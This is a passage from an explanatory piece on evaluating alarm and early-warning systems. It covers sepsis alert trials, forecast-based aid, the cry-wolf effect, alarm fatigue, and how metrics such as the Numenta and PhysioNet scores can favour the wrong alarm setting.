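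The validation could also have the opposite error from the one in the ten-alarm table. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics. The alarms were live, so an alarm could prompt staff to place those orders in a doubtful case. The case would then be recorded as sepsis, and the alarm would count as correct. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests this didn't happen often.

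The new version's AUC also depends on the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score and 0.62 using every prediction. None of these studies measured whether the alarms saved anyone.

### Observing alarms without a response

To find out what a response prevents, researchers have to compare it with what happens after similar alarms when nobody responds, or when people respond in the usual way. The most reliable method is a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides which patients, wards or districts have the alarms. In the comparison group, the software can record alarms without showing them to staff, so that researchers can compare patients who triggered an alarm in both groups. Hospitals often randomise whole wards, because a nurse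 who sees alarms for some patients may start treating the others differently.

A service that is already running can withhold a few alarms at random. At the two-crew service's Middle setting, an event would follow 43% of the withheld alarms but 9% of the alarms that a crew answered. Withholding fifty alarms would be enough to make the difference obvious, but it would allow about 17 events that a crew could have prevented. That is hard to defend unless there is real doubt about whether the visits work.

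A service with too few crews already has a comparison group in the alarms it can't answer. The Middle setting leaves 36% of its alarms unanswered because both crews are out, and the managers could compare what follows those alarms with what follows the rest. This works if the alarms at busy times are like the others, but in a storm they probably aren't, since more of them will be true. The study of early transfers to intensive care in northern California used crowding in a similar way, to separate the effect of an intensive care bed from the effect of the patient's condition.

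Another approach is to compare patients just above the alarm threshold with those just below it. The two groups are much alike, but only the first sets off alarms. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, includes a study that used this method and found that patients near a deterioration threshold needed less escalation of care when the alarm went off. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of alarms on patients far above the threshold, who may have the most to gain or be beyond help.

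Many hospitals compare death rates before and after they switch a system on, which gives the alarms credit for anything else that improved at the time. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, studied digital sepsis alerts at four British hospital groups. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four after the alerts were introduced. When the researchers adjusted for existing trends, admission patterns and patient mix, only one group still had a statistically significant fall that they could link to the alerts.

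In a *staggered introduction*, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the alarms, and the wards then get them in random order. During the rollout, researchers can compare the wards that have the alarms with those still waiting. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the alarms. Its weakness is that most of the data with alarms comes from later months and most of the data without them from earlier ones, so the result depends on how well the researchers allow for changes over time.

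In a simulation, researchers can save the state at the moment of the alarm and run it forward twice, once with the response and once without, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did with their robot arms. This allows an exact comparison, but the result is only reliable if the simulation is accurate.

### Trials of hospital alarms

One of the largest trials, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), introduced a sepsis alarm in stages at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alarm went off when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The plan, set out in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, was to run the alarm silently on 45 wards, then make it visible on five more of them every two months.

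The trial analysed 60,055 patients. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alarms, and 3.1% when they couldn't. After adjusting for time and for differences between wards and patients, the researchers estimated that the alarms lowered the risk of death by 15% (95% interval 7% to 23%).

The adjustment is reasonable, because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. Nearly 12% of the patients with visible alarms had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. But the whole benefit depends on that adjustment being right. Staff did respond differently, giving intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14% of patients with visible alarms and 7% of those with silent ones. Some outcomes were worse with visible alarms, even after adjustment:

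| Outcome | Alarms visible | Alarms silent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| New *C. difficile* infection, often a result of antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The American CONCERN trial had a clearer result. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and 0.55% of patients died in the units with the warning system, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The difference is large for a warning system, and a similar result in other hospitals would make it more convincing.

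Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN bases its forecasts on how often and when nurses check a patient, because they watch more closely when something seems wrong. By the standard that Kamran and colleagues applied to sepsis, CONCERN relies on signs that staff have already noticed. Yet it seems to have saved lives, probably because it passed one nurse's worry on to the rest of the team. An alarm that is useless to a doctor who already knows about the problem can still help a colleague who doesn't.

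Another randomised trial, in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), tested warnings about hospital patients whose heart recordings suggested a high risk of death. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome.

Smaller trials of sepsis alarms are inconclusive, even in combination. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised studies with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alarm, but the 95% interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average, which makes a large effect on deaths hard to explain. The paper concluded that there isn't enough evidence to recommend screening for sepsis.

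A broader review of emergency departments, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, was more favourable. It pooled 18 studies, randomised or not, and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alarm (interval 9% to 29%). Its central estimate is close to the other review's and more precise because it includes more data. However, some of those data come from comparisons in which the effects of other improvements can be mistaken for the effect of the alarm.

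Individual trials show that it matters how the response to an alarm is organised. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which the alarm also notified a pharmacist. The typical time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks (24.1 compared with 22.5). In a Thai trial from the same review, an alarm raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the typical time fell by only four minutes because staff were already fast.

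Some of the most impressive figures come from studies that didn't randomise. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a sepsis system called TREWS monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals, and the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alarm within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The patients whose alarms went unaddressed may have been harder to diagnose or on busier wards, and either could have raised their death rate regardless of the delay.

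Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on a system that sent alarms to rapid response teams at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for risk, so part of the improvement came from a change in the patients. Other changes at the hospitals could account for some of the rest.

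The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* describes a trial that should provide better evidence. The trial began in February 2026 with a planned size of 150,000 patients, and will introduce two scores in stages, one for sepsis and one for general deterioration. Trials have to be this large because few ward patients die. Arabi and colleagues calculated that they needed about 65,000 patients to detect a fall in the death rate from 3.1% to 2.5%.

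### Aid sent before a disaster

Reviews of aid sent in response to a forecast are mostly positive. Anticipation Hub's *WFP’s updated evidence base on anticipatory action 2025* describes the World Food Programme's review of 16 of its own studies from 12 countries. The Start Network, a group of aid organisations, has also done a review. Both reviews found that households which got early aid consistently had better access to food and were also less likely to resort to harmful ways of coping, according to Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action*. Both also call for more rigorous studies.

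The measured benefit of early aid depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026), a synthesis for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, notes that earlier studies mostly compared it with no aid. Such a study can show that cash helps people in a flood, but not that cash before the flood is better than cash after it. More recent studies give both groups the same aid at different times.

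In randomised trials in Nepal and Bangladesh, families who received cash before a flood soon had more food and better mental wellbeing than families still waiting for it. In Bangladesh they also took on less high-cost debt and saved more. These differences quickly faded once the second group received the same amount. The early cash spared people some weeks of hardship but had no discernible lasting advantage over aid given after the flood.

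Studies elsewhere found a different pattern. In northern Nigeria, families who received $400 before severe flooding ate no better than those who received it afterwards, but they could reinforce their shelters, protect their belongings and prepare to leave before the water arrived. In Mongolia, receiving $236 before an extreme winter helped poorer herders avoid losing large numbers of animals. Neither study followed families long enough to show whether their later incomes were higher. In Niger, cash given before a drought improved families' access to food more than later aid did, but had no separate effect on their livelihoods.

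Humphrey and Kurtz suggest that early aid protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the payment is large enough and people have something useful to do with it in time. They acknowledge that the trials weren't designed to test the role of severity. The effects of the three conditions are also hard to separate because there are so few studies, each in a different country with a different hazard.

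Before a forecast drought in Somalia, researchers randomly assigned families to receive either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months. Both groups had better food security, but only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses in the short term. Fodder, veterinary care and moving a herd have high upfront costs, which $70 may not cover.

These comparisons affect the threshold at which an agency should act. The cost-loss rule compares acting with doing nothing, but an agency that waits can usually still send aid after the flood, and will then spend the money only if the flood comes. If the aid costs C either way, and sending it early prevents an extra amount of harm G when there is a flood, acting early is worthwhile when

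p > C ÷ (C + G)

Suppose the aid costs 10 units and would prevent 80 units of harm if it arrived early. If the only alternative is no aid, the agency should act when the chance of a flood is above 12.5%. If later aid would prevent 60 of those 80 units, G is 20 and the threshold rises to 33%. If later aid would prevent 75, as the results from Nepal and Bangladesh might suggest, the threshold rises to 67%.

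The formula treats aid as wasted if no flood comes. That is true of sandbags, but a poor family can still use cash for food or school fees, so an agency that sends cash can reasonably act at a lower probability of flooding.

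## How repeated false alarms change the response

A false alarm wastes a trip, and it does further harm if people then ignore the next alarm or respond to it more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. An evacuation alarm in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, has repeatedly gone off when there was no danger. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited, but nobody joined him.

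Even a modest effect of this kind can change which alarm setting is best. With four crews, the invented service prevents slightly more events at the Early setting than at the Middle one. If the crews ignored 13% of Early alarms at random but still answered every Middle alarm they could, the Early setting would no longer prevent more events than the Middle one.

### Trust, fatigue and learning

People may respond less because they no longer trust whoever runs the system. One Carnation resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." Fixing the problem does not always restore trust. In an experiment by LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students who saw poor forecasts first and better ones later did not regain their trust.

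Hospital staff who hear alarms all day become desensitised to them, which is called *alarm fatigue*. It comes from the total number of alarms, including the correct ones. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), a systematic review, reports that an intensive care nurse reacts to 150 to 400 alarms per patient while on duty, which takes up 35% of the nurse's working time.

People may also respond less because they have learned, correctly, how often alarms are real, and ignoring some alarms can then be sensible. Suppose a new nurse expects half of all alarms to be real, and gives that expectation as much weight as experience of four alarms. After ten false alarms, the nurse's estimate should fall to 2 in 14, or 14%. Under the cost-loss rule, the nurse should still take a quick look at the patient but skip any response that costs more than 14% of the harm it would prevent.

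Crews who judge alarms by what they see will underestimate their reliability when the response works, because a prevented event looks like a false alarm. At the two-crew service's Middle setting, such crews would think the alarms about half as reliable as they are.

### Why the best threshold becomes stricter

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, extended the cost-loss rule to account for people responding less after repeated false alarms. They begin with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. Under the original rule, the boy should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms might then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming when only about two-thirds of his alarms had been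 false.

Let q be the *compliance rate*, the chance that someone acts on a warning. When the probability of the event is p, the average cost after a warning is

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

If q is fixed, the best threshold is still C ÷ L, however few people respond, because a warning above that threshold helps those who do. The threshold should change only if issuing warnings at low probabilities makes people less likely to act on all warnings. Roulston and Smith model this as

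q = (warning threshold)^λ

where λ measures intolerance of false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone always responds, and higher values mean that compliance falls faster as the threshold drops.

Take one of their cases, in which acting costs 1, the loss is 100, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, and people are mildly intolerant (λ = 0.2). Their formulas give these results:

| Warning threshold | False-alarm ratio | Share who respond | Average cost |
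|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 40% | 30.5 |
| 10% | 45% | 63% | 19.3 |
| 30% | 35% | 79% | 14.8 |
| 50% | 25% | 87% | 17.8 |

The best threshold is 30%, which halves the cost compared with the 1% threshold that the ordinary rule would set. People get no warning when the probability is between 1% and 30%, but more of them respond to the remaining warnings, when the event is much more likely. The stricter threshold only partly makes up for the lost compliance. If everyone responded to every warning, a 1% threshold would lower the average cost to 1.

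With λ = 1, the best threshold is about 58% even when acting costs almost nothing. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. But a stricter threshold saves less as the action gets more expensive. It saves at most about 30% at a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, and very little at 0.5. It also saves less than 5% when users are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, as they are for extreme weather, because these users respond only to confident forecasts.

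The weak point is the compliance curve, which Roulston and Smith assumed because nobody had measured it. Even their "mild" curve is steep enough that, in the table, the share of people who respond doubles when the false-alarm ratio falls from 49.5% to 35%.

### Tornado warnings and what people do

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, allowing for other influences on casualties. When an area's ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. The effect was about as large as that of lead time. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect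 more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Their data show who was hurt but not who ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis missed. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents after 17 weather events, within about a month of each, and asked how they had responded. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

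The residents seemed unaware of the false alarms. About 65% rated them as very rare, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though more than half of warnings were false in most of the counties. Their ratings didn't predict whether they acted. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have destroyed their trust. Everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio, so the result depends on a comparison of 17 counties, and the storms ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes.

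In four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. On average, about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents estimated 39%. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether respondents said they had acted on a past warning. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, possibly because people who had taken shelter unnecessarily remembered the false alarm.

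These two results conflict, and imprecise data alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect in the second. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the southeastern surveys are consistent with a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for every ten points, compared with the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. The southeastern surveys cover many more counties, but they rely on older memories.

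The surveys and the casualty study conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Lim and colleagues also asked what people would do after a false alarm. They found that 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Someone who looks for more information and then takes shelter will tell a survey that they acted, but they may have acted too late, since a tornado can arrive within minutes of a warning.

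Even a correct warning can look false if it comes early. Black and Ashley (2011) report that Simmons and Sutter found deaths fell most when warnings came 10 to 15 minutes ahead, while longer leads were associated with more deaths than no warning. This may be because people decide a warning was false when no tornado appears soon afterwards. Long leads are also more common for the strongest tornadoes, which could explain part of the pattern. If the first explanation is right, a service that warns earlier should also tell people how long to wait.

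### Experiments with icy roads and paid games

Laboratory experiments can vary false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc had students decide on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile at a 20% chance of frost. A computer advised salting at a threshold that differed between groups, and half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of frost. After excluding some careless or unusual players, LeClerc analysed 354 students:

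| Advised salting at | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Cost per night with advice only | Cost per night with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are averages based on the chance of frost, so luck doesn't affect them. Students with no advice averaged $1,084, and always following the 20% advice would have cost $920.

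Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as Roulston and Smith's model suggests doing, made no statistically significant difference to costs, trust or compliance. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold saved $59 a night, almost half of what perfect compliance would have saved. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, reached the same conclusion.

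Trust also predicted behaviour poorly. Students trusted the 40% advice more than the 10% advice, although the 40% advice missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. But their choices matched it no more often than the choices of students who received no advice. The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect elsewhere, because the false-alarm ratio varied only from 53% to 68% and the students were playing for a few dollars.

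Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, ran a similar game for 100 rounds with real payments. Players could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. When paying cost 75 tokens, it was worthwhile only if the chance of a loss was above 75%. The table shows how often players paid when they should have:

| What players saw | Paid when it was worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% |
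| Recommendation and probability | 82% |
| Probability only | 88% |

Players were less willing to depart from their usual choice the more often past forecasts had been wrong, and this effect was strongest when they saw only a recommendation. Wrong forecasts could be misses or false alarms, so the game doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms. But it does suggest that probabilities help because a player who has seen "80%" has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens than one who was simply told to pay.

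### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

In intensive care, as many as 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically unimportant, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. Many are *non-actionable*, meaning they need no response. For example, a sensor may correctly detect a dip in a patient's oxygen, but the level recovers within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites one study in which 71% of alarms were valid and another in which 17% correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. These figures are hard to compare without knowing how each study defined a good alarm.

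Nurses leave many alarms without a proper response. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) counted a response as ineffective if the nurse silenced, ignored, switched off or was slow to answer an alarm without dealing with its cause. It found that 61% of responses were ineffective before nurses received a manual on managing alarms, and 53% were afterwards. The study had no evidence that false alarms caused the poor responses, but it cites earlier work that identified the number of false and nuisance alarms as a major influence on response time.

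In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) measured how much response times change with the number of alarms. They recorded 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. In the two busier departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average.

| Severity | Typical time until staff confirmed the alarm | Extra alarms per hour that added one second |
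|---|---|---|
| High | 11 seconds | 128 |
| Low | 132 seconds | 4.8 |

At these rates, an extra 120 alarms an hour would delay confirmation by about one second for severe alarms and 25 seconds for minor ones. Staff seem to prioritize the most severe alarms. The delays may not come from fatigue, because hours with many alarms also have many sick patients. The study could also have missed a decline in the quality of the response, because confirming an alarm isn't the same as treating the patient.

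The evidence as a whole supports some loss of response after repeated false alarms, but not the steep fall in Roulston and Smith's example. A manager who raises the warning threshold only to regain compliance will miss more events and may see little improvement in compliance.

### What designers can do

Designers can reduce the number of alarms by adding a delay, without changing the threshold that triggers them. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 recorded alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them. It would also have made every remaining alarm sound 30 seconds later, so a designer should first check how quickly a baby in real trouble needs help.

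Explaining false alarms may protect trust, but there is little evidence that it changes behaviour. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning issued without good reason. These definitions didn't predict whether people took protective action. The National Weather Service had no routine way of telling the public that a warning had been false, or why. In Bolton and Katok's second experiment, explaining how the computer arrived at its recommendations was no substitute for showing the probability.

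The most useful explanation to give crews may be an accurate count of false alarms, based on alarms that no crew was free to answer. Crews who know how often events follow those alarms may be less likely to dismiss the next alarm.

Including probabilities in warnings has the best experimental support, especially alongside advice. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17%. Students who saw only the probability often left the roads unsalted when it was between 17% and 23%, probably because the risk seemed too low to act on. Adding a recommendation helped correct this. An alarm could therefore read "20% chance of flooding. Move the pumps now."

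Graded alerts let people learn how reliable each level is. In the earlier example, a crew could prevent an event after 60% of strong alarms and 15% of weak ones. If every alarm sounds the same, crews will learn to expect a preventable event about a third of the time. With two grades, they can expect little from a weak alarm and still hurry to a strong one. This works only while strong alarms stay accurate, so managers shouldn't upgrade weak ones just to get a faster response.

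## Comparing systems when the measures disagree

Different measures can favour different settings, even after managers have decided how to count alarms and allowed for busy crews. At the two-crew service, each setting is best on at least one measure. The last four rows use Erlang's loss formula to allow for alarms that come in while both crews are out.

| Measure | Early | Middle | Late | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
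| Recall | 90% | 75% | 60% | Early |
| Recall with at least 2 hours' lead | 86% | 60% | 30% | Early |
| False-alarm ratio | 77% | 57% | 29% | Late |
| Utilisation | 76% | 56% | 36% | Early, if busier is better |
| Events prevented, as a share of all events | 34% | 39% | 25% | Middle |
| Events prevented, as a share of dispatches | 22% | 34% | 35% | Late |
| Dispatches per event prevented | 4.56 | 2.92 | 2.83 | Late |

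### Why the measures disagree

Recall and the first success rate are both fractions of the four events a day, but their numerators differ. At the Early setting, recall counts the 3.6 events that had an alarm, while the success rate counts only the 1.3 that the crews prevented.

The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false, and the second success rate is the share of trips that succeed. Late's false-alarm ratio is about half of Middle's, but its trips succeed barely more often. Half of Late's true alarms come too late to use, so many of its trips fail even though the forecast was right.

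Success per dispatch also doesn't depend on the number of crews, so a manager can't use it to decide whether to hire. When both crews are out, the service misses good and bad alarms at the same rate, so success per dispatch equals the share of all alarms that are both true and early enough. At the Middle setting, that share is 34% with one crew or with 20.

Early has the highest utilisation because wasted trips count towards it too.

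### How a better score can mean a worse service

A manager under pressure to improve any one of these measures can usually do so by making the service worse:

| Measure | An easy way to improve it | What happens to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Keep the alarm on all the time | Crews go out at random |
| False-alarm ratio | Wait until the event is obvious | Crews arrive too late |
| Utilisation | Send idle crews on pointless trips | Real alarms find nobody free |
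| Share of events prevented | Leave remote villages out of the count | Those villages get no help |
| Share of dispatches that succeed | Answer only the surest alarm each week | About 27 of the week's 28 events go ahead |

Suppose the managers at the Middle setting add three pointless alarms a day and send a crew to each one if they can. Utilisation rises from 56% to 66%, which might look like an improvement, but the number of events prevented falls from 1.54 a day to 1.27.

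Some scores used to evaluate monitoring software have similar loopholes. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a review of such scores, describes one that counts each unbroken run of alarms as a single alarm. An alarm that never switches off gets a perfect score because it overlaps every event and produces no separate false alarms. Another popular score counts an entire event as detected if the system flags any moment of it. Earlier studies had found that random guessing could beat the leading systems on that score.

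### Choosing between the three settings

The managers can drop Early first. It sends crews out 6.1 times a day and prevents 1.34 events, while Middle sends them out 4.5 times and prevents 1.54. Economists call an option like Early *dominated*, because another option is better on both measures. With unlimited crews, going from Middle to Early was worthwhile if a dispatch cost less than 12% of the harm it could prevent. With two crews, it isn't worthwhile even if dispatches are free. This assumes that two hours' warning is as good as five. If longer warnings prevented more harm, the managers would have to compare the harm prevented rather than the number of events.

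Middle prevents more events than Late but needs more trips, so the managers have to decide whether the extra events are worth the extra trips:

extra cost per extra prevented event = extra dispatches ÷ extra events prevented

Middle makes about 1.65 more dispatches a day than Late and prevents 0.54 more events, or about 3.1 extra dispatches for each extra event prevented. Middle is the better choice if preventing an event is worth more than the cost of those dispatches. If a dispatch costs $1,000 and an event does $20,000 of damage, Middle is clearly better, because about $3,100 of extra dispatches prevents $20,000 of damage.

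Comparing the averages in the first table can lead to the wrong choice here. Suppose preventing an event is worth exactly three dispatches. Middle looks acceptable because it averages 2.92 dispatches per prevented event, but the additional events it prevents compared with Late take 3.1 dispatches each, so Late is slightly better.

The averages also leave out the cost of keeping crews on duty. Suppose this equals the cost of eight dispatches a day at every setting. The full cost of each prevented event is then 10.8 dispatches at Late, 8.1 at Middle and 10.5 at Early. Late, which had the lowest cost per success when only trips counted, now has the highest. Its cost per success exceeds Middle's once keeping crews on duty costs more than about a quarter of a dispatch a day. The extra cost of 3.1 dispatches stays the same, because both settings have the same crews on duty.

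Late's lead in success per dispatch is also too small to measure. The service would need about 35,000 dispatches at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference by the usual statistical standard. That would take 21 years at Middle and longer at Late. The difference in the share of events prevented, 39% against 25%, would show up after about 185 events at each setting, or roughly six and a half weeks. Both estimates assume that the managers can tell which events the crews prevented, which is difficult.

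Adding options to the comparison can change which one is best. If the forecast scores can separate strong alarms from weak ones, as in the earlier example, holding the last free crew for strong alarms dominates plain Middle. It prevents 1.63 events a day with 3.6 dispatches, and utilisation falls to 45%. Early also becomes competitive again if someone phones each site before a crew is sent. If the calls dismiss two-thirds of the false alarms and no true ones, Early prevents 2.11 events a day with 4.7 dispatches, though the calls also take staff time.

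### The Numenta benchmark

Researchers often avoid these comparisons by combining several measures into one *composite score*. This produces a clear ranking, but the score's weights set how many false alarms an extra detection is worth.

Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, or NAB, named after the software company where they worked. It tests programs that look for unusual patterns in data such as server loads and machine temperatures. Each labelled anomaly has a window of time centred on it, and only the first alarm in the window counts. The credit for that alarm is

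timing credit = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

where y is −1 at the start of the window and 0 at the end. The credit is 0.99 at the start, 0.85 in the middle and zero at the end. Under the standard weights, which Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams*, list along with two alternatives, the total is

raw score = timing credits − 0.11 × false alarms − missed windows

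The penalty for a false alarm shortly after a window is less than 0.11. A program that never raises an alarm gets a final score of 0, and a perfect one gets 100.

Catching an anomaly at the start of its window instead of missing it adds 1.99 points, counting the penalty avoided, enough to offset 18 false alarms. Lavin and Ahmad chose the standard weights so that random alarms covering a tenth of the time would score zero on average. They didn't estimate how much harm a false alarm does, and they call the two alternative sets of weights "somewhat arbitrary".

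The timing credit also poorly suits a service whose responders have to travel. An alarm in the middle of the window comes at the moment of the anomaly, with no lead time, but still earns 86% of the credit for the earliest possible alarm.

The choice of weights can change the winner. This table applies the three sets of weights to the two-crew service, giving every hit full credit for timing:

| Weights | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Early | Middle | Late |
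|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 1 | 74 | 70 | 59 |
| Stricter on false alarms | 0.22 | 1 | 57 | 64 | 57 |
| Stricter on misses | 0.11 | 2 | 79 | 71 | 59 |

The Early setting scores best with two of the three sets, although the managers should drop it first. If a miss is weighted 1, Middle scores better than Early once a false alarm is weighted above 0.15. The scores would be the same whether the service had one crew or ten, so even when the right setting ranks first, it does so by chance.

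Dhyani and Mukherjea (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry*, used the benchmark to compare programs that monitor IBM's cloud service:

| Program | NAB score | Anomalies caught, out of 18 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 29.1 | 6 | 110 |
| Transformer (improved) | 26.7 | 6 | 155 |
| GRU (improved) | 21.3 | 5 | 66 |
| GRU (original) | 17.0 | 4 | 121 |

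TimesNet has the highest score, but it caught just one more anomaly than the improved GRU and raised 44 more false alarms. An engineer who has to investigate each alarm could reasonably prefer the GRU.

The false alarms seem to have barely affected TimesNet's score. A program that catches six of 18 anomalies can score at most about 33, even with perfect timing and no false alarms. With a penalty of 0.11 each, 110 false alarms would have lowered that score by about 34 points, to near zero. TimesNet scored 29, so most of its false alarms must have had a much smaller penalty, either because they came just after a window or because the scoring used different weights.

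Dhyani and Mukherjea also found that lowering the alarm threshold could raise the NAB score while sharply increasing false alarms. They rejected those thresholds as impractical despite the higher scores.

*Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, repeating an earlier criticism that NAB gives too much credit for avoiding false alarms and tolerates low recall. Both complaints can be fair, since the same weight can be too low for one user and too high for another. According to *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018), NAB can also fail to distinguish quite different detectors, partly because it ignores every alarm after the first in a window. This omission matters less to a dispatcher who would also ignore the later alarms.

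### The sepsis competition

In 2019 the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge invited teams to predict sepsis in intensive care patients. The organisers wanted warnings at least six hours before onset, and they designed a score for this purpose. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, explain that a program decides every hour whether each patient's alarm should be on, and every decision earns or loses points:

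| Time | Alarm on | Alarm off | Gain from having it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 6 hours before | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Any hour, for a patient who never has sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Between 12 hours before onset and three hours after it, the values change in straight lines. The final score is

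normalised utility = (total − total with no alarms) ÷ (best possible total − total with no alarms)

so a program that never alarms scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

In the last column, an alarm gains twice as much for being on three hours after onset as for being on six hours before, which the organisers probably didn't intend. An early alarm that stays on still scores higher overall because it gains points for more hours. One that starts six hours before onset and stays on until three hours after gains 15 points, while one that starts only at onset gains 7.3, about half as much, despite giving no lead time.

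The 15 points also equal the penalty for 300 hours of false alarms. Because the penalty is per hour, one ten-hour false alarm loses as many points as one-hour false alarms for ten different patients. The long alarm might bring a nurse to the bedside once and the short ones ten times, so a hospital short of nurses would need to count the visits.

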